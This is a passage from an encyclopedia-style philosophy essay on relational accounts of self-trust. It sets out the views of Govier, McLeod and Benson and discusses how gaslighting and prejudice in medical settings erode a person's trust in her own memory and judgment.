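# Relational accounts of self-trust and how manipulation and gaslighting erode it

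## What self-trust is and what makes an account of it relational

A person who trusts herself relies on her own competence and motives and feels broadly positive about them, while accepting that they may fail her. Philosophers call trust in one's own perception, memory, reasoning and judgment intellectual self-trust, or sometimes epistemic self-trust. Since the 1990s, several philosophers, including Trudy Govier, Carolyn McLeod and Karen Jones, have defended relational accounts, which hold that a person's self-trust depends on how other people treat her. These accounts bear on an old question in the theory of knowledge about what entitles people to rely on their own minds, and on a newer question about how manipulation and contempt damage people.

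Suppose that on Sunday evening, in the kitchen, Ruth's partner Daniel agrees to drive her mother to hospital on Thursday. When Ruth mentions the lift on Wednesday, he replies without hesitating that he never agreed to it and that they never had the conversation. What does Ruth need in order to go on believing that they did?

*Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (Zagzebski 2013) lists the ways people check a memory: against perception, against other memories, by reasoning, and against the testimony of others. Sometimes one check settles the matter at once. In an example from *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017), Zagzebski seems to remember turning off the sprinklers, hears them come on, and immediately drops the memory. Ruth has no evidence that would settle her question so quickly. The conversation left nothing to see or hear, and Daniel is the only other witness. She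 has other memories of the evening (the radio was on, she was drying a pan), but they come from the same faculty that Daniel has just called into question. She can find some support by reasoning that she would have asked her brother if Daniel had refused, but this relies on her remembering that she didn't ask.

So she needs to let her memory count against his word without further proof. She also has to trust her motives, at least enough to dismiss the thought that she is inventing a promise to win a quarrel. None of this requires certainty. *First Steps in an Epistemology of Collective Intellectual Self-Trust* (El Kassar, 2022) describes the self-trusting person as someone who has doubts and can be unsettled by criticism, but who can stop questioning at some point and build on her conclusions.

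Ruth might be wrong, since people misremember conversations, and Daniel may be sincere. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, holds that one should give up a firm opinion for someone else's when one has good empirical grounds to think the other person more expert on the matter. Ruth would have such grounds if she had often found Daniel right and herself wrong about such things. Without them, she has no more reason to rely on his confidence than on her own.

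### Trust and reliance

Philosophers mostly use "trust" for something that happens between two people. The usual starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which asks how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that it will do something, without expecting goodwill or commitment. In Baier's example, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they go on relying on the shop. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. But they have lost confidence that the people around them mean them no harm. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and she first defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

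Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, as the story goes, set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Someone who trusts also puts something she values in another person's care and lets that person judge how to look after it, within limits that normal people can work out. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond those limits, even if he means well.

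The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives two objections to Baier's appeal to goodwill. People seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Someone who eats the leftovers of a colleague who always packs too much lunch is merely relying on the colleague, but if the two have planned to eat together and the food doesn't come one day, the person left hungry has a grievance. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute between Baier and Hawley, because both views imply that only someone who can let you down is a fit object of trust, which excludes things like shelves and alarm clocks.

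This makes self-trust puzzling. Ruth's memory has no will and has made her no promises, so on Baier's terms she can rely on it and be disappointed in it, but not trust it. If Ruth instead trusts herself, a person, then the truster and the trusted are the same, and it is unclear to whom she is making herself vulnerable or what it would mean for her to bear herself ill will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept self-trust as coherent only if it shares important features with trust between people.

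An account of self-trust should explain which features of trust in others carry over to trust in oneself. Govier (1993) does this by starting from the criteria for trusting a friend. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, argues that people depend on themselves as the managers of their faculties and can let themselves down in that role. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, describes self-trust as a disposition to rely on one's faculties, combined with positive feelings and confidence in one's own willpower.

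### The individual picture

Relational accounts respond to an older view that self-trust is confidence in one's own faculties and that other people have no part in making it. The best-known defenders of this older view are Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, Lehrer (1997), in *Self-Trust*, and Zagzebski, who elsewhere accepts the comparison with a machine outright: "Trusting myself in this sense is like trusting my car." All three are concerned with scepticism, the worry that nobody can show that their beliefs match the world at all.

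1. Anyone who wants an assurance that her faculties are reliable has to test them.
2. Every test she can carry out uses at least one of those faculties. She checks a memory by looking, or a first look by a second, and she needs reasoning to draw a conclusion from either.
3. A test supports its result only if the faculties she uses in it are reliable.
4. So she can test any one faculty with the help of the others, but a test of all of them together has to assume part of what she wanted to establish.
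5. Hence nobody can prove, without circularity, that their faculties as a whole are reliable.

Fricker calls this circularity epistemic. The conclusion need not appear among the premises, but someone who didn't already know whether her methods of inference worked could not come to know it through the argument. Even a purely logical proof relies on short-term memory, since the reasoner has to hold the steps in mind. Descartes notoriously argued in this kind of circle when he vouched for clear and distinct perception by appealing to a good God, whose existence he had proved by clear and distinct perception.

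Foley thinks later attempts fare no better. Donald Davidson argued that the nature of belief rules out our being mostly wrong, but his case for that theory of belief is intricate philosophy that relies on the same faculties that are in doubt. We also cannot dismiss the sceptic for using reason to attack reason, because the sceptic may assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, and then try to show that rigorous use of them turns up evidence against them.

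People have to form beliefs even without non-circular support for the reliability of their faculties, and self-trust takes the place of that support. Zagzebski defines self-trust as having the confidence one would have if the support existed. It has two parts, assuming that one's faculties are generally reliable and actually relying on them. She still sees some value in circular tests, since many beliefs fail them. In the conclusion to his book, Foley (2001) calls self-trust a leap of intellectual faith that no further argument can remove. He thinks the leap is rational because there is no alternative, provided that one keeps criticising one's opinions from the inside.

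Lehrer makes self-trust the keystone of a person's system of beliefs. A person accepts that she is trustworthy in what she accepts. This premise supports her other beliefs, and some of those support it in return. Lehrer doesn't object to this circularity because he thinks being reasonable consists in having beliefs that cohere. Zagzebski also appeals to coherence, but extends it to emotions and acts of will.

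Dormandy reviews the objections to these arguments. On Lehrer's view, a person who accepted only beliefs that supported her own infallibility would be justified, which can't be right. Foley's claim that there is no alternative holds only for one's faculties as a whole. Giving up on them altogether would be paralysing, but a person can manage without a belief on some particular matter. This second objection matters for Ruth, who can't stop using her memory but can give up her belief about Sunday evening. The circularity argument explains why she needs some confidence in her faculties as a whole, but it gives her no reason to hold on to the single memory Daniel has challenged.

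Foley and Zagzebski would presumably tell Ruth to reflect carefully and keep whatever survives. Fricker complains that Foley doesn't worry enough about reflection that leads people to doubt their own methods. Dormandy reports a more pointed version of this objection from the philosopher Mari Mikkola, who argues that conscientious self-examination misleads people targeted by negative stereotypes because they tend to be too cautious or self-critical. Something similar could happen to Ruth without any stereotype. If Daniel has been correcting her memory for three years, she will find three years of apparent mistakes when she reflects on her record.

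### Where other people come in

Foley and Zagzebski argue that because I trust my own faculties and other people have the same ones, consistency requires me to trust theirs too. Fricker denies that consistency requires this and thinks we learn from experience who is reliable about what. On both of these individual accounts, a person already has self-trust and uses it to decide whom else to believe. Relational accounts reverse this order. A child learns to trust her eyes and her memory partly because adults take her reports seriously, and an adult may lose that trust if the people close to her stop doing so.

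The two approaches tend to use different terms. As a rule of thumb, El Kassar says, writers who use "intellectual self-trust" mostly work in or near feminist philosophy and ask about social power and life in unjust societies, while writers who use "epistemic self-trust" mostly ask whether we are justified in relying on our faculties in the face of scepticism. She notes that Foley is an exception, using "intellectual self-trust" when discussing scepticism. The sceptic's question is the same whoever Ruth is and whatever her relationship to Daniel, but a feminist philosopher will ask what Daniel stands to gain if Ruth gives way, and whether she faces testimonial injustice, which means that people habitually give her less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is.

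Much of the feminist interest in self-trust comes from an interest in autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs and choices by one's own reasons and values. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, traces the word, which joins the Greek for "self" and "rule", to the self-governing city states of ancient Greece. Stoljar (2024) explains in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that early feminist writers were suspicious of the ideal because it seemed to them to promote a masculine picture of what a person should be. Later feminist writers tried to save the ideal by making room for social relationships, and the result is called "relational autonomy". Self-trust affects autonomy fairly directly. If Ruth begins to check with Daniel what they agreed before she decides anything, her choices will increasingly follow his reasons.

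A distinction from the autonomy debate also applies to self-trust. In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) distinguishes causally relational accounts, on which relationships help to produce and sustain autonomy, from constitutively relational ones, on which a person's social environment or standing is part of what her autonomy is. On a causal account of self-trust, other people bring about a person's self-trust and can destroy it, while on a constitutive account, certain relations with other people are part of what self-trust is.

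The causal and constitutive versions of a relational account differ on whether someone completely isolated can have self-trust. Suppose that a surveyor is washed up alone on an island and lives there for nine years. She keeps a calendar, stakes her life on her memory of which pools dry up in which month, and calmly corrects that memory when it turns out wrong. Nobody ever confirms anything she thinks. On the causal version, she can still have self-trust, because other people gave it to her while she was growing up and it has lasted. El Kassar writes that support from others maintains self-trust as well as developing it, so one might expect nine years of isolation to weaken hers, but whether it does is an empirical question. On the constitutive version, she stands in none of the required relations, so whatever she has is not self-trust, or is only part of it.

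That is hard to believe about someone who shows every ordinary sign of trusting herself. A defender could reply that her past relations count, or that she still argues in her head with people she used to know. But if relations that ended nine years ago are enough, the view differs little from the causal one.

The constitutive version is more plausible when a person has companions but they are insincere. Two women might have the same confidence and the same habits of mind. One has friends who treat her word as evidence, while the other's friends have agreed to humour her without her knowledge. The second woman plainly lacks something even before her confidence is affected. She may lack part of self-trust, or her self-trust may be intact and she may lack recognition, that is, being someone whose judgment counts with others. The causal version fits the second description, and the example alone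 doesn't rule it out.

In the autonomy debate, critics object that constitutive accounts invite paternalism and imply that many of us are much less autonomous than we think. Humphries (2025) defends these accounts against both charges in *Defending Relational Autonomy*. A parallel worry arises for self-trust. Suppose Ruth writes down what she remembers of Sunday, asks her brother to do the driving, and goes on believing that Daniel agreed. If having a partner who credits her memory were part of self-trust, she would fall short of it here, even though she is relying on her own memory against Daniel's denial.

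## Govier's account, 1993–1998: self-trust modelled on trust in others

If Ruth can trust herself while Daniel contradicts her, her attitude ought to have something in common with trust in another person. In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), Trudy Govier started from what trusting others involves and argued that people can take the same attitude towards themselves. She also thought they need to, because without self-trust a person has neither autonomy nor self-respect.

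### The marks of trust, turned inward

Pinto (2013), in *Govier on Trust*, describes Govier's view of trust as an attitude that is based on beliefs and feelings and brings expectations with it. In one of Govier's examples, we trust a man without hesitation to deliver a parcel but feel ambivalent about letting him repair a computer. The parcel's sender has a positive sense of his motives and competence, since she thinks that he means to deliver it and can find the address. She is willing to depend on him, so she hands it over and goes home instead of following his van. She also accepts being vulnerable, since she bears the loss if he loses the parcel. Govier adds a disposition to see what the trusted person says and does in a good light, so if the parcel is late, the sender thinks of traffic before theft.

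All the marks of trust in others also appear when the sender trusts herself to deliver the parcel. She doesn't suspect that she will "forget" it because she dislikes the recipient, and she thinks she can manage the journey. She promises it by six and makes no other arrangement, though she knows she could fail. If she finds it still in the hall at noon, she blames a busy morning and doesn't conclude that she is hopeless. Like trust in others, her self-trust can be limited to certain tasks, so she may still not trust herself with the computer.

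A person who trusts herself has to be both the one who trusts and the one who is trusted. Carr, in *Self-trust and self-confidence*, describes two ways this could work. One divides a person into interests that can doubt or overrule each other, and Carr thinks Govier has something like this in mind. The other, which he prefers, divides her into earlier and later selves. When a woman driving off on holiday remembers locking her door but goes back to check, her later self doubts her earlier one. This model fits Ruth, who on Wednesday depends on her Sunday self to have heard Daniel properly. It also partly explains how someone can be vulnerable in trusting herself, because the self who sets out at five can let down the self who promised the parcel by six.

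The disposition to see oneself in a good light matters most for someone in Ruth's position. According to Burrow, in *Bodily Limits to Autonomy*, Govier's self-trusting person keeps a positive view of herself despite "superficial" evidence or criticism from others. A single flat denial from Daniel is presumably superficial, but three years of denials wouldn't look superficial, and Govier's marks of self-trust don't include a way for Ruth to discount them.

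### From self-trust to autonomy

Govier's argument that autonomy requires self-trust can be set out in steps.

1. An autonomous person judges for herself what is going on, decides what to do about it and carries out her decision, guided by her own values.
2. Other people and events keep challenging her, and she has to act anyway.
3. Someone who is insecure about her values, motives and capacities "cannot think and act effectively" under such challenges.
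4. Being secure enough in these things to depend on them is what trusting oneself amounts to.
5. So nobody can be autonomous without self-trust.

A similar argument would cover self-respect, though less convincingly. Someone who respects herself gives her own judgment and interests some weight when others disregard them, and she would have little reason to do so if she thought her motives bad and her judgment worthless. But a man in the early stages of dementia may stop trusting his memory, and then his judgment about money, and still insist that the staff knock before entering his room. He doesn't need to think himself competent to respect himself as a person.

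The claim about autonomy is harder to refute. Carr describes a long-time smoker who wants to quit but knows from past attempts that he will give in to the craving. He takes up snacking to beat it, then starts to exercise when he gains weight. Carr uses him to illustrate a divided self, but he also looks like a counterexample to Govier, since he distrusts his own resolve and governs his life rather well because of it. Govier has a good reply. The smoker trusts his memory of the earlier attempts, his judgment about what will work, and his reasons for wanting to quit, and he relies on these to manage the part of himself he distrusts.

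A better counterexample is someone who relies on herself without the positive attitude. Suppose a translator expects most of her decisions to turn out badly and suspects that she takes on political books out of vanity. But she knows of no better judge, so she makes up her own mind by her own values and doesn't give way when editors object. She relies on herself as Baier's customers keep relying on a shop they have lost faith in. Her autonomy doesn't seem to lack anything.

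Govier could answer that hardly anyone is like this, and that most people with so low an opinion of themselves would give in to the first confident editor. That is probably true, but it makes premise 3 a generalisation about human psychology, with exceptions. The argument then supports the weaker conclusion that autonomy needs a reliance on oneself that holds up under pressure, and that most people need self-trust to have it.

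### Core self-trust, excess and self-esteem

On Govier's account, autonomy needs "core" self-trust, not self-trust in everything. Core self-trust is best understood as a basic security about one's values, motives and ability to judge and decide. The smoker has it, and so does someone with no sense of direction who always asks the way.

Carr gives a reason to doubt that anyone could lack self-trust altogether. If a woman distrusts herself about everything, she must also distrust her self-distrust, which weakens it. He therefore confines self-trust to particular abilities and projects. If he is right, core self-trust needs to be more than the trust that even the most insecure person retains, because a condition everybody meets can't be used to distinguish people who are autonomous from people who aren't. But his argument may work only against someone who has judged herself untrustworthy and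 would defend that judgment. A person can feel unsure of herself about everything without having made such a judgment.

Govier also allows that a person can have too much self-trust, in several senses. In what she calls the epistemic sense, the person has more confidence in her character and capacities than past experience and evidence warrant. This is in tension with Govier's 1997 book *Social Trust and Human Communities*, where she says that trust in general involves confident expectations that go beyond what strict induction would warrant. If all trust goes a little beyond the evidence, going beyond it can't be enough to make self-trust excessive. Govier needs to distinguish either between degrees of going beyond the evidence or between going beyond it and going against it. The second distinction is more useful to Ruth, who can't prove her memory of Sunday evening but has no good evidence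 against it either.

Carr also objects that Govier's remark on excess shifts from trust to confidence. He holds that self-confidence concerns whether one will do what one intends, while self-trust comes earlier, when a person moves from wanting something to intending it. A man might be confident of getting through a speech he has agreed to give and still not trust himself to decide which invitations to accept. Burrow does not separate the two in this way, because a person who doubts their own competence already falls short of trusting themselves. Burrow's view fits Govier's criteria for trust better, since they require a trusting person to feel positive about competence, among other things.

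Govier uses "self-esteem" to mean a basic acceptance of oneself. Someone who has it thinks, without comparing herself to others, that she is fundamentally worthy and adequate. Self-trust involves depending on oneself for something and self-esteem doesn't, so the man with dementia can keep his self-esteem while he stops relying on his memory. It is less clear whether self-trust can exist without self-esteem. Carr reports that Govier makes self-trust sufficient for self-esteem, and Burrow reports that she makes self-esteem essential to self-trust. These claims are logically equivalent, though they suggest different views about which attitude supports the other. Both imply that nobody trusts herself without esteeming herself, which is false for particular skills, since a surgeon may trust her hands, her judgment and her intentions towards her patients but think herself worthless outside the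 hospital. The implication is more plausible for core self-trust, which includes security about one's own values.

Govier (1998) returned to the subject in *Dilemmas of Trust*, where the chapter *Self-Trust* comes after three on friendship and the family and before one on self-respect and self-esteem. Govier still holds that trusting someone involves expectations about their motives and competence. She also stresses that trust comes in degrees and that there can be good or bad reasons for it. A later chapter lists what to consider in judging whether to trust someone, including character, actions and circumstances. In the 1997 book, Govier had also distinguished implicit trust, our default until something gives us reason to pause, from the reflective trust that may survive the pause. She was writing about believing what other people say, but Pinto thinks the distinction has wider uses, and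 it fits memory well. Ruth normally trusts her memory implicitly. Daniel's denial makes her stop and think, and if she still believes that he agreed, her trust has become reflective. Someone who contradicts her every day can keep her from ever returning to implicit trust.

### Other people's part

None of Govier's marks of self-trust refers to anyone else's opinion of the person who has it, and the surveyor alone on her island meets them all. The account is therefore not constitutively relational. It applies the structure of trust between people to one person's relation to herself. It still allows a causal version, in which relationships with others affect self-trust, and the works Govier cites include a dissertation by Doris Brothers on disturbances of trust in victims of rape and incest.

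When other people do appear in Govier's argument, they often cause trouble by questioning, criticising, ignoring or insulting someone. Govier says strong self-trust will be "a major source for resistance and emergence" when a person is ignored or insulted. Many feminist writers would add that insult and neglect also wear self-trust away. Both claims can be true, because a person with plenty of self-trust may be able to lose some and still resist. But Govier doesn't explain where strong self-trust comes from, or how someone who has lost hers could regain it while the insults continue.

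Burrow's answer, in *Courage, Self-Trust, and Self-Defence*, is training in self-defence. If her partner is really holding on, a student either can escape a tight grip on her wrist or can't, and repeated success gives her a confidence that doesn't depend on anyone's good opinion. Burrow argues that this confidence also helps people who fear violence to hold their position when someone is merely angry with them. Her argument is philosophical, and she doesn't measure how far the confidence spreads. The effect seems likely enough for a woman who keeps quiet because she is afraid. Training would do less for Ruth, whose trouble is that she has no test of her memory of Sunday that she could visibly pass.

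### Benson on being fit to answer

Paul Benson's "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994) gives other people a larger role. Benson argues against the theory that a person acts freely if she would accept, on reflection, the process that produced her motive. Allen (2008) defends this theory in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* and retells Benson's main case. The case involves gaslighting, which is treatment that leads a person to stop trusting her own perception, memory or judgment. Benson adapts the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tricks his wife into thinking that she is losing her mind, but removes the trickery. In his version, the husband is a respected Victorian psychologist who sincerely attributes his wife's distress to a defect in her intellect, as medical opinion of the time would have done. She believes him, loses confidence in her decisions and avoids company, because she feels unworthy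 to act in front of others.

The wife in the film would reject the way she came to doubt herself as soon as she learned of the lies, but the psychologist's wife has believed a sincere expert, as most reasonable people would. The theory therefore seems to count her as free, and Benson thinks she plainly isn't. Although she can still reason, she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of what others expect. Benson concludes that free agency requires this sense of one's own worth.

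Allen replies that the wife would also reject the process if she found out that the diagnosis was false. He recognizes that this argument would apply to too many cases, since someone who takes an umbrella because of a wrong weather forecast has also acted on a falsehood, and nobody would call her unfree. So he limits it to beliefs that damage a person's ability to evaluate herself, which he calls primary self-esteem. Benson answered in correspondence that the wife still has her deliberative skills and only no longer trusts herself to use them competently. Allen thinks this concedes his point, since she can't bring herself to use those skills on any important decision. They now agree that losing self-trust makes her unfree, but disagree about whether the loss has anything to do with answering to others.

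To show that it doesn't, Allen describes Friedrich, who thinks himself a hopeless misfit, believes he could never explain himself to anyone, and becomes a hermit. Friedrich can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, and Allen counts his choice as free. But Allen supports this verdict by supposing that Friedrich had resolved earlier in life to withdraw if the people around him became intolerable. This weakens the example, since the choice may be free because Friedrich made it before he came to think himself unworthy of company. Without that resolution, he looks much like the psychologist's wife.

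Allen is more persuasive when he argues that the damage can be done without any falsehood. Someone who constantly points out a person's real faults, and suggests that they can't be fixed, can harm her ability to assess herself as much as a liar could. Daniel might do Ruth the same harm even if he only ever mentioned her real lapses.

Benson's condition covers something that Govier's marks miss. Ruth could be sure of her memory and her motives and still feel that it isn't her place to contradict Daniel in front of his friends. She would then have Govier's marks but fail Benson's condition. But his condition concerns how a person sees herself, and she might feel fit to answer when nobody around her is prepared to listen. Tanesini, in a later chapter on autonomy, treats actual recognition separately and argues that people can be intellectually autonomous without it. Their autonomy then loses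 its epistemic value, she argues, because that value lies in marking them out as fit to give testimony. Benson later defended an account of autonomy that is described as "constitutively relational" in its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

### Trusting oneself in a role

*Self-Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy* co-written by Suddhasatwa Guharoy, defends Govier's idea that self-trust resembles trust in others. It presents self-trust as a "nonprototypical variant" of trust between people and, like Govier's work, treats it as essential to autonomy. It starts from the observation that we often trust people in a social role. The PhilPeople abstract of Guharoy's companion paper makes the same point about parents, teachers and neighbours, and adds that Baier noticed such trust but did not explore how it works.

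Govier had already said that trust is often relative to a role. Applying this to the self helps to explain why self-trust can be damaged in some areas of life more than others. A nurse may trust herself completely on the ward and hardly at all as a mother, if her colleagues rely on her and her family mocks her. Role-relativity also complicates the link with autonomy, since losing self-trust in one role needn't threaten a person's ability to run her life. The article distinguishes general and universal forms of self-trust from the role-mediated one, and the general or universal form is more likely to be what autonomy requires.

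Govier described one kind of excessive self-trust as self-trust that does not fit the evidence. The article goes further, holding that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy, just as too little can. An example from Allen makes this more plausible, even though a very self-assured person seems unlikely to let others run her life. A supervisor who wants a menial job done regularly tells an employee who lacks confidence that she is the only one in the department who can do it right. She comes to depend on the praise, stops critically examining her own abilities, and keeps doing the job for him.

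## McLeod's account, 1999–2002: oppression and self-trust in reproductive medicine

Govier left it unclear how contempt erodes self-trust. Carolyn McLeod took up this question in reproductive medicine, where patients make intimate decisions in front of people with much more authority. For her dissertation, McLeod (1999) combined autobiographical sketches of women's experiences with her own observations from a clinical practicum. She argued that many of these women felt towards themselves much as we feel towards other people we trust or distrust. In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (2002), she developed the theory through cases of miscarriage, infertility treatment and prenatal diagnosis.

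### Trusting oneself and trusting others

McLeod defines self-trust as an "attitude of optimism about our own competence and moral integrity". Competence applies as easily to oneself as to others. A patient can trust a radiographer to read a scan and trust herself to describe a pain. McLeod replaces Baier's goodwill, which was hard to apply to oneself, with moral integrity, which is roughly a commitment to stand by one's values. Integrity is easier to apply because a patient can wonder whether she will stand by her values.

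Goodwill isn't enough for trust in others either. In the notes to her *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on trust, McLeod describes an employer who cares about the women who work for him but keeps hard tasks from them because he assumes they would find them frustrating. The women can see that he means well and still not trust him. McLeod therefore agrees with philosophers who think that trusting someone involves expecting them to share some of one's values. This condition matters less in self-trust, since a person's values can't differ from her own, but she can still be unsure which of her wishes express them. A woman on her third round of infertility treatment might ask herself whether she wants a child or just can't face disappointing her family.

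One objection to theories of this kind is that they require a moral motive where none is needed. For example, someone can trust her sense of direction without having a view about her integrity. But McLeod offers integrity as the motive in prototypical cases of trust, and people do care about living up to their values when they make decisions about pregnancy.

Self-trust, like trust in others, is more than a belief. A person can believe that a colleague is trustworthy and still distrust him, and a patient can accept every argument that she is fit to decide and still feel that she isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the view that trust and distrust are emotions, each sustains itself by drawing attention to the evidence in its favour and away from the rest. People can't simply will these attitudes to change, but they can cultivate trust by putting themselves where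 they will notice reasons for it. We normally keep our distance from people we distrust, but a patient who distrusts herself can't do that. She can only put off the decision or hand it to somebody else.

McLeod is a reliabilist about justified trust. She holds that trust is justified if and only if reliable processes form and sustain it, whether or not the person can say what those processes are. One reason for this view is that much of what shapes our trust, such as body language or veiled forms of oppression, affects us without our noticing. The same test applies to self-trust, but it is harder to check whether self-trust meets it. A patient can use her own judgment to assess her surgeon's record, but using that judgment to assess its own reliability would be circular, so she looks to other people for some of the evidence.

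### How prejudice gets into the evidence

McLeod's theory depends on the idea, set out in Constance Perry's review of *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, that we judge how far to trust ourselves partly by inner cues and partly by how others respond to us. If their responses keep conflicting with our own value judgments, we may decide that we are the ones who are wrong.

That is often a sensible thing to decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fair listener dismisses one in five of a woman's accurate reports and four in five of her mistaken ones. A dismissal is then four times as likely if she is mistaken. If she starts out thinking she is as likely to be right as wrong, and three such listeners independently dismiss the same report, she should think she is 64 times as likely to be wrong as right. But if the three listeners share a prejudice and dismiss nine in ten of her reports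 whether or not they are accurate, their dismissals give her no evidence either way. The two situations feel the same to her. To tell them apart, she would need to know how these people treat others, or how they treat her when she is plainly right.

McLeod's case of Anna, which Stoljar retells, follows this pattern, though it concerns feelings and not facts. Anna miscarries at six weeks and is in considerable emotional turmoil, but the people around her show little sympathy for her grief. McLeod explains that people tend not to think the death of a fetus warrants grief, so they pressure women and their partners not to grieve. They say things like "it was a blessing in disguise", probably meaning to be kind. In McLeod's phrase, they fail to "give uptake" to what the woman feels. Anna gets no sign from anyone that grief is a fitting response, and she comes to feel incompetent to put her emotions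 into words. She stops trusting her ability to say what she feels, although her memory and her grasp of the medical facts are unaffected.

Anna's listeners can believe that she is sad and still treat her sadness as out of proportion. Nobody accuses her of lying, which makes this different from testimonial injustice. The listeners' reaction is also harder to contest, because there is no disputed fact for her to check. The connection with oppression is looser than one might expect, since McLeod's remark also covers partners, and a grieving father could presumably lose confidence in the same way. McLeod holds other people only partly responsible for Anna's difficulty. Grief alone can leave a person lost for words, and one woman's story can't show how much each cause contributed.

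The gendered part of the theory is clearer in clinical settings. McLeod points to physicians' cultural authority and the unequal power between many doctors and their female patients. A doctor who dismisses a woman's worry seems to be reporting medical knowledge, not just offering an opinion as a friend would.

Prejudice can also be self-fulfilling. Perry describes a woman who distrusts herself to make complicated medical decisions because people have consistently told her that uneducated women can't. If she would in fact decide badly at present, her distrust is what McLeod calls well grounded, meaning that it fits her abilities. It is also unjustified, because she would have heard the same messages even if she were capable. McLeod adds, in the notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone with no self-trust has no opportunity to learn from her mistakes. A woman whose relatives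 and doctors always decide for her gets no practice, so a prejudiced opinion of her abilities may become accurate.

### Informed, uncoerced and not autonomous

Perry's patient could easily meet the usual requirements for consent. Her doctor explains the options, she understands them, nobody threatens her, and she signs. Her choice would then count as autonomous on what Stoljar calls a thin conception of autonomy. Uma Narayan, for example, counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. In *Relational Autonomy, Self-Trust, and Health Care for Patients Who Are Oppressed* (2000), McLeod and Sherwin argue that a patient can be informed and uncoerced and still lack autonomy, because oppression has damaged her self-trust.

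The argument is plausible because information helps only someone who is prepared to draw a conclusion from it. If the patient thinks her conclusions are worthless, she will look to the doctor for the answer, and her signed consent will reflect his judgment rather than her own. More information might even make things worse by giving her more to feel incompetent about.

Deferring to a doctor isn't in itself a sign of damaged self-trust. A patient who asks which of two drugs has fewer side effects is being sensible. It is more worrying if she asks whether to continue a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis and does so because she believes that someone like her can't judge such things, since the answer depends on what she values and what she thinks she could cope with. Another patient might ask the same question because she is exhausted and has known this doctor for twenty years, and a consent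 form wouldn't show the difference between them.

Narayan sets a low standard for autonomy to limit when the state may interfere in people's choices. If damaged self-trust removed autonomy, doctors might feel entitled to overrule the patients whom oppression had harmed most. Perry reports that McLeod doesn't draw this conclusion. McLeod thinks doctors should keep treating oppressed patients as autonomous agents and help them decide. She and Narayan could both be right if a low standard determines when others may overrule a patient and a more demanding one determines what they owe her before she chooses.

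McLeod's standard is also more demanding than Govier's. She holds that acting autonomously involves meeting moral responsibilities to oneself, so a patient must affirm her own moral worth, whatever she then chooses, and her self-trust must be justified. Stoljar classifies the account as constitutively relational because justified self-trust depends on facts about a person's competence and not only on her attitudes. But these facts aren't relations with other people, so the surveyor alone on her island could meet the condition. McLeod seems to hold the causal version about self-trust itself.

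### What health care providers owe

McLeod argues that health care providers have a duty to reduce the barriers to women's self-trust, as part of their duty to respect patients' autonomy. Her argument depends on the idea that respecting autonomy includes supporting the abilities it requires. If respect only meant leaving people alone, a doctor who hadn't damaged a patient's self-trust would have no duty to help her with it. Medical practice already follows a similar principle in informed consent, which requires doctors to explain treatments as well as to avoid lying about them.

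According to Perry, McLeod wants providers to point out inaccurate beliefs and to guide self-distrustful patients through the decision in ways that build their self-trust. With the uneducated patient, a doctor might say that a lack of schooling doesn't disqualify her from deciding, ask what each option would mean for her life, and take her answer seriously. With Anna, it might be enough to say that many people grieve after an early miscarriage and to give her time to put her feelings into words. McLeod focuses on changes individual physicians can make, but she grants that changing the culture of medicine would do more good.

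Goering (2008), in *Postnatal reproductive autonomy*, extends this approach to new parents, who face many decisions at home or in neonatal intensive care with little chance to think clearly. Their self-doubt is partly justified, since someone who has never looked after a newborn isn't yet good at it. Reassurance alone would therefore mislead them, and supervised practice seems better because it can improve their competence as well as their self-trust.

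Correcting someone's inaccurate beliefs can also lower their self-trust, and sometimes it should. Suppose a pregnant woman takes a positive screening result as proof that the fetus has a condition, when the test only estimates the chance of it. When her doctor explains this, she trusts her own reading of test results less. McLeod wants self-trust to be justified, which rules out overestimating one's competence as well as underestimating it, so the doctor's duty isn't simply to keep the woman's self-trust high. The correction comes from a reliable source, concerns one skill, and leaves the woman better able to decide. The doctor would be wrong, however, to conclude from the mistake that her patient can't judge how much risk to accept.

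This reply assumes that the doctor judges her patient reliably. A doctor who thinks poor women are usually confused will sincerely "correct" beliefs that are true. On McLeod's theory, the patient's loss of self-trust is unjustified, but she may have no way of knowing that. Ruth is in the same position. If Daniel denies whatever it suits him to deny, his corrections are an unreliable process, and the self-distrust they produce is unjustified however carefully she arrived at it. McLeod can therefore explain why three years of denials may be poor evidence, which Govier's criteria could not, but her theory doesn't help Ruth find out whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that reliabilist theories don't require people to have good reasons of their own for trusting, even when a great deal is at stake.

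Perry also considers McLeod's book biased because it portrays assisted reproduction and prenatal testing as almost always oppressive and harmful to women. She thinks McLeod's conclusions still hold, but worries that the bias will put off the obstetricians and fertility specialists to whom McLeod addresses her recommendations. The bias also creates a problem for McLeod's theory. If these technologies were nearly always oppressive, a woman who confidently chose one would seem to hold an inaccurate belief for her doctor to correct. The doctor could then dismiss her judgment in the way McLeod objects to.

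### Self-trust that survives

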